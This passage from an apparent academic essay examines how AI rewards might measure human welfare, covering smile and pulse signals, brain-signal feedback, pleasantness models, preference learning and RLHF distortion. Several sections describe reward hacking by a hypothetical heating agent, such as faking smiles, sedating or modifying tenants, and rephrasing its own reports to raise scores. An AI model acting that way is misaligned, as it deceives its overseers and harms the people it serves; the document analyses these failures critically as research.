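In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) made an early proposal to use signs of happiness as a machine's reward. He argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because rules are ambiguous and the machine could exploit the loopholes. He wanted engineers to give machines a love of humans instead. They would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then use this learned recognition to reward more powerful machines when people are happy and penalise them when they are not. Hibbard already saw a danger in reducing happiness to one number, since a machine that maximised average happiness might earn reward from the deaths of unhappy people.

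Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a different danger in a book chapter circulated in 2006. A network trained to recognise smiling people might respond the same way to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A superintelligent machine with that network as its reward might then cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

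Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the problem isn't stupidity. If the training pictures show smiling people as positive examples, and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones, then "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit them perfectly. Which of the two a network learns depends on how it generalises, because none of the pictures shows a microscopic smiley face, which would distinguish them.

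Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger. The contradiction disappears once we separate the agent from the recogniser that scores it. An agent can know that a smiley face isn't a person and still collect reward for making one, if engineers froze the recogniser earlier and it scores smiley faces highly. Hibbard was right that engineers could easily train a network to reject smiley faces, but this only deals with mistakes someone has anticipated.

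Yudkowsky then added that even a perfect recogniser of smiles would not be enough, since a powerful machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. By 2008 Hibbard's proposal was about "long-term life satisfaction" rather than happy faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different flaw, which was that a machine could maximise this satisfaction by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy, and considered the smiley-face argument moot from then on.

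The smiley faces and the modified humans are separate failures. Suppose the heating agent earns reward for smiles recorded by a camera in each flat. If it hangs a poster of a smiling face in front of Ann's camera, or wires her own face into a smile, the score is a misreading because it is high even though Ann is no happier. If the agent instead gives Ann a drug that makes her delighted with a freezing flat, the score is accurate, but the agent has changed her.

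Better instruments would detect the poster but would not help with the drug. A strict hedonist may even struggle to explain what is wrong with the drug if it is safe and keeps working. People who agree with Hibbard that modifying Ann would be an error must think that her welfare depends on more than how she feels, such as on what she wanted before the agent modified her, which a pleasure sensor doesn't measure.

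### What a smile is evidence of

Happiness is difficult to read from a face even when nobody is trying to game the measurement. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how they express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. One expression can also go with several emotions or with none, as when a person scowls in concentration.

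A later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found an average correlation of about 0.3 between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it, so expressions account for only about 9% of the variation in reported feeling.

A weak signal can still be useful if its errors are random, because they cancel out over thousands of readings. But differences in how people and cultures show their feelings remain. If Ben smiles readily and Cal hardly ever does, warming Ben's flat by a degree produces more visible happiness than warming Cal's. An agent that adds up smiles will then send the heat to Ben, even if both men enjoy it equally.

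### A driver's pulse as a reward

Smiles have worked as a training signal for a narrow purpose. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) cites a sketching program whose drawings produced significantly more positive expressions in viewers after it was trained on people's smiles. McDuff and Kapoor's own experiment used the pulse. When people are startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the vital organs and working muscles, and the pulse wave in the fingertip shrinks.

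McDuff and Kapoor had four licensed drivers, two men and two women, each steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one index finger. They scaled the height of each driver's pulse wave to run from 0 to 1 over the whole recording, with low values meaning more stress. Then they trained a neural network to predict this number from the car's camera images, reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels. They tested the network on the last quarter of each recording, and its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. Random guesses had errors 0.21 higher on average, but they are easy to beat, and always guessing each driver's average would have been a harder test.

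The network's prediction, r̃, then became part of the reward for an agent learning to drive through the maze:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task and λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that driving fast beside a wall scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for calm, while driving more slowly in the open scores 0.5 and 0.8. If λ is 1, only speed counts, so driving beside the wall gets the higher total. If λ is 0.25, driving in the open totals 0.725 and driving beside the wall totals 0.375.

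The agent had three tasks: keep its speed up, get far from its starting point, and reach a goal. A collision cost 10 points and ended the attempt. In all three tasks, it learned faster from a mixture of the two rewards than from either alone, and middling values of λ such as 0.25 worked best. When λ was low, the agent stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried starting with the pulse reward alone and quickly phasing it out, which taught the agent to avoid crashes sooner than a constant mixture did.

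They then tested whether the network had only learned to detect walls by replacing its prediction on the speed task with a reward for distance from the wall. The agent did worse, so the network had apparently learned something more, perhaps the danger of taking a sharp turn at speed.

The experiment succeeded in its purpose of teaching a car caution, but it is far from measuring welfare. Nobody was in the car while the agent learned, so the reward was a guess about what a person's pulse would have done. In the main runs that person was a single driver, a 31-year-old man whose network had the largest error of the four, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the others.

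The scaling would also distort a sum over people. Two of the drivers found the maze very stressful and two only a little stressful, but the scaling set every driver's most stressed moment to 0 and calmest moment to 1. This range normalisation makes one driver's mild unease count as much as another's fright.

### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe feelings by their valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Terror and delight are both high in arousal, while contentment and hopelessness are both low. A hedonist wants to measure valence, but the pulse mostly reflects arousal. McDuff and Kapoor describe their signal as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal.

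This matters far more in a home than in a maze full of walls, where nearly everything exciting is also bad. Ann's pulse may react in much the same way to a burglar as to a last-minute goal by her team, so an agent rewarded for keeping her calm would try to prevent both. The reward would also be high for a tenant who is too depressed to get out of bed, much as it was for the car that hardly moved.

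Kahneman and colleagues suggest supplementing people's reports with bodily signs and relying on what the measures have in common. That would help, because people can say whether their excitement is pleasant. But the measurement would then depend mostly on the reports, and the agent could no longer avoid asking people questions.

### Brain signals as feedback

Brain activity seems closer to the feeling itself, and several recent experiments have used it to train robots. One technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), tracks blood flow in the front of the brain with a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) had 25 people wear the headband while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict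 from the brain data whether the performance was good or bad.

The results are F1 scores, which combine how much of the bad play a classifier detects with how often its detections are correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.50. The classifiers averaged 0.67 on people whose data they had trained on. On new people they scored between 0.44 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Training further on a small sample of the new person's data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57.

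A follow-up paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used brain recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot arm learn to pick up a cube and put it down. Its classifiers distinguished good actions from bad ones with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72. The arm learned faster when the decoded signal was added to the agent's estimates of the future reward from each action, but adding the signal to the reward itself made little or no difference. That is discouraging for a utilitarian designer, who would want to put the signal in the reward.

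Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, had more success with the reward. Kim used error-related potentials, brief electrical responses that scalp electrodes can detect when a person notices a mistake. A decoder estimates the probability that such a response has occurred, and the neural part of the reward is 1 minus that probability, so a 30% probability gives 0.7. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people in the data.

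Late in training, a simulated robot arm with this reward completed its task 39% of the time, compared with 54% for a detailed hand-designed reward and zero for a reward that covered only success and collisions. However, the brain recordings came from an existing dataset that Kim replayed during training, so nobody was watching the arm as it learned. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal than that a live human brain can supervise a robot.

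### Welfare or a verdict on the agent

An error-related potential is evidence of what a person thinks of the robot's last move, which can differ from how well the person is doing. Somebody who watches a simulated arm drop a cube may notice the mistake and not mind, and a patient may be in agony while the surgeon does everything right. If Ann thinks the heating agent has opened the wrong valve, her brain may register an error even though her flat is about to become comfortable.

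The fNIRS experiments measure welfare even less directly, because their labels came from how good the agent's actions were for the task, not from anything the participants felt or said. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect the participants' own judgment. A classifier trained on these labels learns which brain activity goes with good robot control, and a participant who was bored throughout or preferred the clumsy robot cannot correct it.

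A verdict is still useful, but it is more like a rating or a preference than a measure of pleasure. Its main advantage is that it requires no speech or movement, so it could include people who can't press a button or make a facial expression. It would still miss anyone without a headband.

### Legal limits in Europe

The EU's AI Act would make some welfare rewards of this kind illegal, however well they worked. The Act became law in 2024, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, in workplaces and educational institutions. There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so an employer may still use a system that detects tired drivers. Its stated reasons for concern include the limited reliability of emotion recognition and the way expressions vary between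 cultures and situations, which are also the main findings of Barrett and colleagues.

The ban applies even when the aim is to improve people's welfare. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in the same month, the medical and safety exception does not cover monitoring employees' general well-being or stress levels, which is what a welfare reward would do. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Subject to those duties and to privacy law, a landlord could let the heating agent learn from the tenants' faces, but not from the faces of people working in an office on the ground floor.

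## Models trained to predict how pleasant a situation is

An agent choosing a valve setting has to predict how people will feel afterwards, while a sensor only measures how they feel now. A language model can make this prediction from a written description, without a camera or headband. For example, it should rate "I woke up in a warm flat" as more pleasant than "I woke up in a freezing flat".

### The utilitarianism task in ETHICS

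*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts, one of them called utilitarianism. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote short scenarios for the utilitarianism part, then ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, from the perspective of a typical person from the United States. In one pair, somebody bites into either an apple or a laundry detergent pod that looks sweet but tastes sour. In another, somebody learns on their birthday or at their wedding that they have cancer, and the birthday scenario ranks as more pleasant.

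Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair of neighboring scenarios in a set. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it, which left about 23,000 pairs.

The task's name is misleading because no item involves total welfare or trade-offs between people. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can still agree that a sour apple is more pleasant than detergent. A model that does well on the task can predict pleasantness, which is one input to a utilitarian reward if hedonism is true.

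The model gives each scenario s a score U(s), and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

Here s₁ is the scenario that workers ranked as more pleasant, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if s₁ scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. To test the model, Hendrycks and colleagues scored each scenario separately and checked whether the scores matched the workers' ranking.

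They used two test sets. To build the harder one, they trained two small language models on part of the data and, from the rest, kept the examples on which those models did worst.

| Model (2020) | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of word vectors, ignoring word order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3, rating scenarios from 1 to 10 after a few examples | 73.7% | 64.8% |
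| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

Some later results are higher, but they are hard to compare. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, report 88% for GPT-4 on 100 pairs from the hard test. They showed GPT-4 both scenarios at once and asked which one a normal American would prefer, so it produced no scores that an agent could add up. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found that GPT-4, given a few examples, performed 1.1% worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large.

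Two papers report lower accuracy than Rodionov and colleagues. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-70B from 76% to 82%, and utilitarianism was the hardest ETHICS category for every model it tested. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports 70% for a model that saw no examples. This ranged from 62% to 71% when the researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from or towards a "consequentialist" direction. *JETHICS* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored above 90% on a Japanese counterpart of the dataset.

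None of these papers covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably beat Llama 3.1-70B comfortably.

### Well-being in embeddings

A language model may already encode pleasantness before anyone trains it on pleasantness rankings. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for it in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. The embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 have 1,536 numbers each. Freire and colleagues embedded every scenario in the training set and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. A scenario's position along that direction was its score. They needed the workers' rankings only to learn which end was pleasant and where to set a threshold.

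This one direction ranked 73.9% of the normal test pairs correctly, almost as many as BERT-large did after it was trained on the whole dataset. Using 300 directions, weighted to fit the workers' rankings, raised the best result to 81.84%.

The 73.9% result is less surprising given how the dataset was made. Workers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness is a likely candidate for the main difference between them. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of dataset helps the method somewhat. The same analysis of a million cooking recipes would presumably find a different direction. Averaging word vectors alone reached 67.9%, which leaves about six points for anything subtler than the general tone of the words. The 73.9% was also a standout result among many combinations of model and prompt.

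### Pleasant videos

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to video. The researchers collected 26,670 clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds, and removed the sound. Up to nine workers compared each pair of clips, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least eight agreed. The researchers then trained a video model with essentially the same loss as before.

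The best version ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly. It was first trained to recognise human actions in a separate video collection, and without this training its accuracy was only 63.4%. Ordering lists of three or four clips was harder, and the best model got the whole order right 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

Other workers had reported which of 27 emotions each clip made them feel. The amount of joy they reported predicted which of two clips was more pleasant only 51% of the time, which is about chance. All 27 emotions together predicted it 89.6% of the time. This suggests that any reward that relies on a single emotion, as Hibbard's smile detector did, may measure pleasantness poorly.

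Mazeika and colleagues asked workers which clip *other* workers would find more pleasant, so each person was guessing at the consensus, and the agreement rule then discarded pairs on which tastes differed. The question was also about the viewer's pleasure, rather than that of the people in the clip. Some clips came from collections of mishaps, and a skateboarder's fall may be fun to watch but not to experience. If the heating agent sent its camera feed to this model, the model would estimate how much a stranger would enjoy watching Ann, and the score could be high when she slips on an icy kitchen floor.

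Mazeika and colleagues discourage people from deploying systems based on these ratings, because emotional responses differ between cultures and individuals.

### From predictions to actions

The simplest use of a pleasantness score is as the reward itself. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained models on the ETHICS utilitarianism pairs with the same loss and noted that such scores could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. A designer can also train an agent for some other purpose and use welfare predictions to restrain it.

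Researchers have tried restraint in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe its annotations. One records the well-being, happiness and pleasure of each character in a scene. Another, disutility, covers actions that reduce the well-being of characters other than the player. An agent's total disutility is the number of scenes in which it does this:

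D = number of scenes i in which u(cᵢ) < 0

Here u(cᵢ) is the effect on the other characters' well-being in scene cᵢ. D counts only occasions of harm, regardless of severity, so insulting a guard adds as much as burning down a village, and rescuing the villagers afterwards subtracts nothing. Minimising D is closer to following a rule against harming people than to maximising the utilitarian sum.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to score points in ten of the games. They separately trained classifiers to predict from a scene's text which choices involved disutility, deception, killing and so on. During play, they mixed the agent's preferences with those of a classifier:

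π(a) = (1 − α)P_agent(a) + αP_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and α is the weight on the classifier. Suppose the agent would rob a merchant with probability 0.9, while the classifier assigns robbery 0.2. With α at 0.5, the probability of robbery becomes 0.55.

In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and disutility is relative to an agent that acts at random. For the steered agents, the disutility figures are from agents steered on disutility alone, but the points are averages over agents steered on different attributes.

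| Agent | Points | Disutility |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 176.6 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 117.9 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 102.5 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 96.4 |
| Penalised for predicted harm during training | 27.7 | 106.3 |
| Steered by the true annotations | 13.1 | 66.4 |

At α = 0.5, steering removed 42% of the disutility but also 47% of the points. When the classifier had full control, the agent scored no better than random play and did only slightly less harm. The last row shows that the games allowed much less harm than that, so the classifier must have missed most of the opportunities to avoid it. It flagged 91% of the harmful choices, but its F1 score of 0.22 implies that only about one in eight of the choices it flagged was harmful.

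The agent penalised during training comes from earlier work. Its training lowered its estimate of an action's value whenever a model predicted enough harm from that action. This agent lost only two points and did nearly as little harm as the agent steered at 0.5. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method works without retraining, which is convenient, but the older method seems to offer a much better trade-off between points and disutility.

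Steering also works in reverse. When Mujtaba and colleagues flipped the sign and used α = 0.6, the penalised agent's disutility rose from 106 to 117.

### Can the scores be added?

The test accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a sum over people also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose two models score four states of a flat like this:

| Flat | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
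| Warm | 7 | 7 |
| Mild | 6 | 3 |
| Chilly | 4 | 1 |
| Freezing | 0 | 0 |

Both models put the four states in the same order, so they are equally accurate on every possible test pair. Suppose the heating agent must choose between warming Ann's flat while Ben's freezes and keeping both flats chilly. The first model gives these options totals of 7 and 8, so the agent keeps both flats chilly. The second gives them totals of 7 and 2, so the agent warms Ann's flat and lets Ben's freeze. A designer couldn't use accuracy to choose between the models, even if both scored 100%.

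The training loss ties the gap between two situations' scores to how reliably people choose one over the other, not to how much better it is. Askell and colleagues give the conversion for Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Suppose 99% of people would rather have an ordinary day than a paper cut, and 99% would rather have a paper cut than a broken leg. Both gaps in the model's scores are then 4.6 points. If an ordinary day scores 0, a paper cut scores −4.6 and a broken leg −9.2. An agent adding these scores would break one tenant's leg to save three others from paper cuts, because a total of −9.2 is higher than −13.8.

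This unit resembles Edgeworth's smallest noticeable difference, but it measures how well people can tell situations apart when judging them rather than when experiencing them.

ETHICS makes the unit even harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the most disputed sets and trained on a single ranking for each remaining pair, so a 4–3 majority counts the same as a unanimous one. The gaps between scores then tend to reflect how easily a model can predict from the wording which scenario the majority preferred. They also note that utilities have no fixed zero or unit. This doesn't make the sum unreliable when one model scores a fixed group, but unevenly stretched gaps do, as the example of Ben's freezing flat shows.

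U also doesn't account for who is in the situation. Ann, whose nerve disorder makes cold agonising, gets the same score for a freezing flat as Ben unless the description mentions her disorder. The model therefore assumes interpersonal comparability by treating everybody as if they had the feelings of a typical American. This protects the sum from a tenant who exaggerates, but no worker compared Ann's gain with Ben's loss. In the examples that Hendrycks and colleagues print, both scenarios in a pair are versions of one person's situation. Designers could ask workers whether having one warm tenant and one freezing tenant is better than having two chilly ones, although the answers would mix views about welfare with views about fairness.

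The way a designer describes an outcome matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues published some of the scores that RoBERTa-large gave after training:

| Scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| I saved 1,000 people's lives today | 8.8 |
| I saved 1,000,000 people's lives today | 9.3 |
| I saw a starving child in Nigeria | −10.9 |
| I saw lots of starving people in Nigeria | −7.8 |

The first two scores are sensible estimates of the rescuer's pleasure, since nobody could feel a thousand times happier about the larger number, but they are absurd as estimates of total welfare. To get that total, a designer would have to write a separate description for each person affected and add the scores, instead of scoring one description of the whole outcome.

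Adding scores over time can cause a similar problem. The same model scored a mother's promise of $10 today at 6.3 and a promise of $10 next month at 4.8. If the designer also sets the discount factor γ below 1, the delay may count twice.

### Searching for high scores

An agent that maximises one of these scores will look for whatever scores highest, even if the high score is a mistake by the model. RoBERTa-large scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. If the heating agent writes the descriptions of its own results, it can gain 1.9 points by rephrasing one, without changing the heating. The model also scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at 11.5, so an agent choosing between the prizes would pick the smaller one. It could not reject inputs, so it would score even a meaningless string of letters.

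If somebody else wrote the descriptions, the agent could not rephrase them. It could still gain by sedating the tenants, because a true description such as "I felt calm and comfortable all day" can leave out the sedative.

None of the papers on pleasantness models discussed here reports an experiment in which an agent or a search program looked for high-scoring inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues left tests with deliberately misleading inputs to future work. Their hard test set provides some indirect evidence that such a search would find errors. They chose its items because two small models did badly on them, but the much larger ALBERT-xxlarge also did worse, with accuracy falling from 81.9% on the ordinary test set to 67.4% on the hard one. Some of the hard items may be ambiguous. But if items chosen because one model gets them wrong also mislead another, an agent searching for errors in the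 model that rewards it should find them even more easily.

Askell and colleagues ran a more direct test on computer code. They trained models to score whether a program was correct, generated 100 attempts at each problem, and checked how often the top-scoring attempt worked. For some models, the top-scoring attempt became less likely to work as the number of attempts grew, even though having more to choose from should help or at least do no harm. Anyone can discover this kind of mistake in code by running it, but a pleasantness score can only be checked with the people whose feelings it was supposed to predict.

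## Choices, comparisons and ratings as measures of satisfied preferences

An agent can find out what people want and score itself on whether they get it, instead of predicting how they will feel. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, this is the right thing to measure. The data are also easy to collect, because people make choices all day and often rate a service when asked. But "what people want" has several meanings, and choices and ratings are imperfect evidence for all of them.

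### Kinds of preference

A choice is something a person does, such as turning the heating off. The preference behind it is a state of mind in which the person wants one thing more than another. An informed preference is what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. A self-regarding preference concerns only the person's own life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contrasts self-regarding preferences with all-things-considered preferences, which include a person's moral and social concerns.

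Four cases pull these apart:

- Dan smokes every evening and wishes he could stop.
- Eve grew up in unheated houses and asks for nothing warmer than 14 °C.
- Cal keeps his radiator off because he wrongly believes it gives off fumes.
- Ann wants a sick child she once read about to recover. The child recovers, but Ann never finds out.

| What the reward counts | Dan | Eve | Cal | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
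| Choices | Smoking is good for him | 14 °C is enough | Radiator off | No choice to observe |
| Actual preferences | He wants to smoke and to stop | 14 °C is enough | Radiator off | Her life went better |
| Informed preferences | Still in conflict | Unclear | Radiator on | Her life went better |
| Self-regarding preferences | Still in conflict | 14 °C is enough | Radiator off | No effect on her |

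Information corrects Cal's mistake but changes little for Dan, who already knows that smoking is bad for him. Eve's preference is adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to what was available. A month in a warm flat might change her mind, either because she would learn what warmth is like or because she would get used to it. If she only got used to it, her new preference would be no better informed than the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

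Counting only self-regarding preferences gives a more plausible answer about Ann. It also avoids double counting in the utilitarian sum, since the child's recovery already raises the child's own term. If it raised Ann's term too, a child with many well-wishers would count for more than a child with few. The restriction excludes malicious preferences too, such as a wish that Cal should freeze. But self-regarding preferences are hard to separate from others, because many parents would say that their child's happiness is part of how their own life is going.

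### What a choice reveals

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences". Since people don't always choose what they prefer, AI researchers usually assume some noise:

P(c) ∝ e^(βU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the utility the person expects from it, and β (beta) is how reliably they choose what they prefer. They choose at random if β is 0 and almost always choose the best option if β is very large. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in scores multiplied by β.

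The formula treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. For example, people misjudge small probabilities and respond differently when the same options are worded differently. An agent using the formula would infer from Dan's smoking that he has a strong preference for cigarettes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that we cannot rule out from choices alone that people are trying to get what they want *least*, even if we favor simple explanations. This is because replacing U with −U and β with −β in the formula leaves every probability the same. We therefore have to assume that people mostly pursue what they want, which is reasonable for most choices but doubtful for Dan's.

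### Russell's case for preferences, and a reply

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a well-known case for preference-based machines in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) and, more briefly, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, but they can seldom specify one completely and correctly, and a capable machine will resist interference even when its objective is faulty. Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

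The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose the heating agent estimates that turning off Ann's bedroom radiator at night has a 60% chance of being 10 points better for her and a 40% chance of being 10 points worse. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 2 points. If it asks first, and Ann refuses whenever the change would be bad for her, the expected value is 6 points. If the agent were already certain how the change would affect her, asking would not raise the expected value.

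The advantage of asking depends on how well Ann knows what is good for her. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. Dan, for example, might be wrong that often about cigarettes.

Russell's "preferences" are broader than welfare because they include everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so Ann's wish for the sick child counts. That makes sense for a machine that serves one person, but adding up such preferences over many people brings back the problems of double counting and malice. Russell leaves these problems open and lists the preferences of evil people and comparisons between persons among the unsolved problems.

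Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong foundation, because people form them from deeper values and reasons. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate these standards. They add that developers already do something like this implicitly. When people compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which would make their own lives better.

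If that is right, adding up the judgments does not necessarily measure welfare. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. The total might fairly measure immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the legal and moral objections. In other comparisons, people report a moral view instead of a preference about their own lives, as when raters refuse to minimise casualties.

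This criticism of the data is convincing, but the proposed alternative is less useful to someone who needs a number for w. Standards for a good heating agent might require it to be honest and follow instructions, but not settle whether it should warm Ann's flat or Ben's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the rule a system follows from the standard people use to judge the results. A utilitarian could therefore accept role-based rules and still need a measure of welfare to judge them.

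### RLHF as a voting rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to the comparisons of many people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a reward model that can give every option any score, this user ranks the options in the same order as the Borda voting rule. The Borda rule ranks options by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative.

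Take the first three heating plans, which Ann scored 9, 5 and 1, Ben 5, 7 and 5, and Cal 5, 6 and 5. Suppose each tenant always prefers the higher-scoring plan and chooses at random when two are tied:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | – | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Plan B | 67% | – | 100% | 83% |
| Plan C | 33% | 0% | – | 17% |

The reward model would rank plan B first, although plan A has the higher total, 19 to 18. Ann's four-point preference for A over B and Cal's one-point preference for B each count as one vote.

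Real reward models can do worse than the Borda rule. They have to score options that nobody has compared, so one set of parameters determines every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. This violates the condition in Harsanyi's theorem that what is better for everybody is better overall. Near-copies can also affect the scores. If a developer's language model writes one answer in twenty slightly different ways, those copies can change how the reward model scores everything else.

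### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues asked how far this kind of training can fall short of the highest average utility. In their model, each user's utility for each answer is between 0 and 1. Users choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, again with the difference in utility multiplied by β, and every user has the same β. The developer sees comparisons from any number of users, but in the basic case only one from each. The loss, which they call distortion, is a ratio:

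distortion = best possible average utility / average utility achieved

A method's distortion measures its worst result over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users in the worst-case population get half the welfare they could have had.

If a user mistakenly picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. Now suppose there are 1,000 tenants and a long list of heating plans. For 187 tenants, plan A has a utility of 1 and every other plan has 0. For the other 813, plan A has 0 and every other plan has 0.1. Plan A is best because its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for any other plan.

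The comparisons don't show this. The 187 tenants choose plan A 99% of the time. The other 813 barely care, so they choose the alternative only 61% of the time, and the combined vote splits 50–50. Votes between any two of the other plans also split 50–50, since nobody cares which of them wins. No amount of data of this kind would therefore reveal that plan A is special. A developer who guesses will almost certainly pick another plan and lose a factor of 2.3 in welfare.

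Votes understate strong preferences because the probability of voting for the preferred plan levels off as the preference gets stronger. The 187 tenants care ten times as much as the others, but their probability of voting for the plan they prefer is only about four times as far from 50%. If the developer could ask one tenant the same question many times, the share of answers for plan A would show how much that tenant cares. A single answer doesn't, because a person who cares slightly and a person who cares intensely can both say "A".

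With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time against any other policy's, and it doesn't use a reward model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the three answers.

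| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far training changes the model | Distortion when the model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result is the most worrying because developers usually keep the model close to its original behaviour. It arises when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but can misrank the other answers, which are the ones the trained model has to choose from.

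### The common scale and the common β

These guarantees assume that utilities can be compared between people. A utility of 0.1 has to mean the same for everyone, and everyone has to have the same β. The data depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so if Ann's β were 9.2 and Ben's 4.6, a difference of 0.5 for Ann would produce the same answers as a difference of 1 for Ben. A developer who assumes a common β would conclude that the two care equally, when Ann cares half as much but answers more consistently. The developer would therefore give too much weight to people who answer more consistently.

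The ratio also requires a utility scale with a meaningful zero, which a utilitarian ranking of plans for a fixed group does not need. If every utility in the example were 1 point higher, plan A would still be better by the same amount, but the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. The distortion figures are therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating how much welfare a real system loses.

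### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian?

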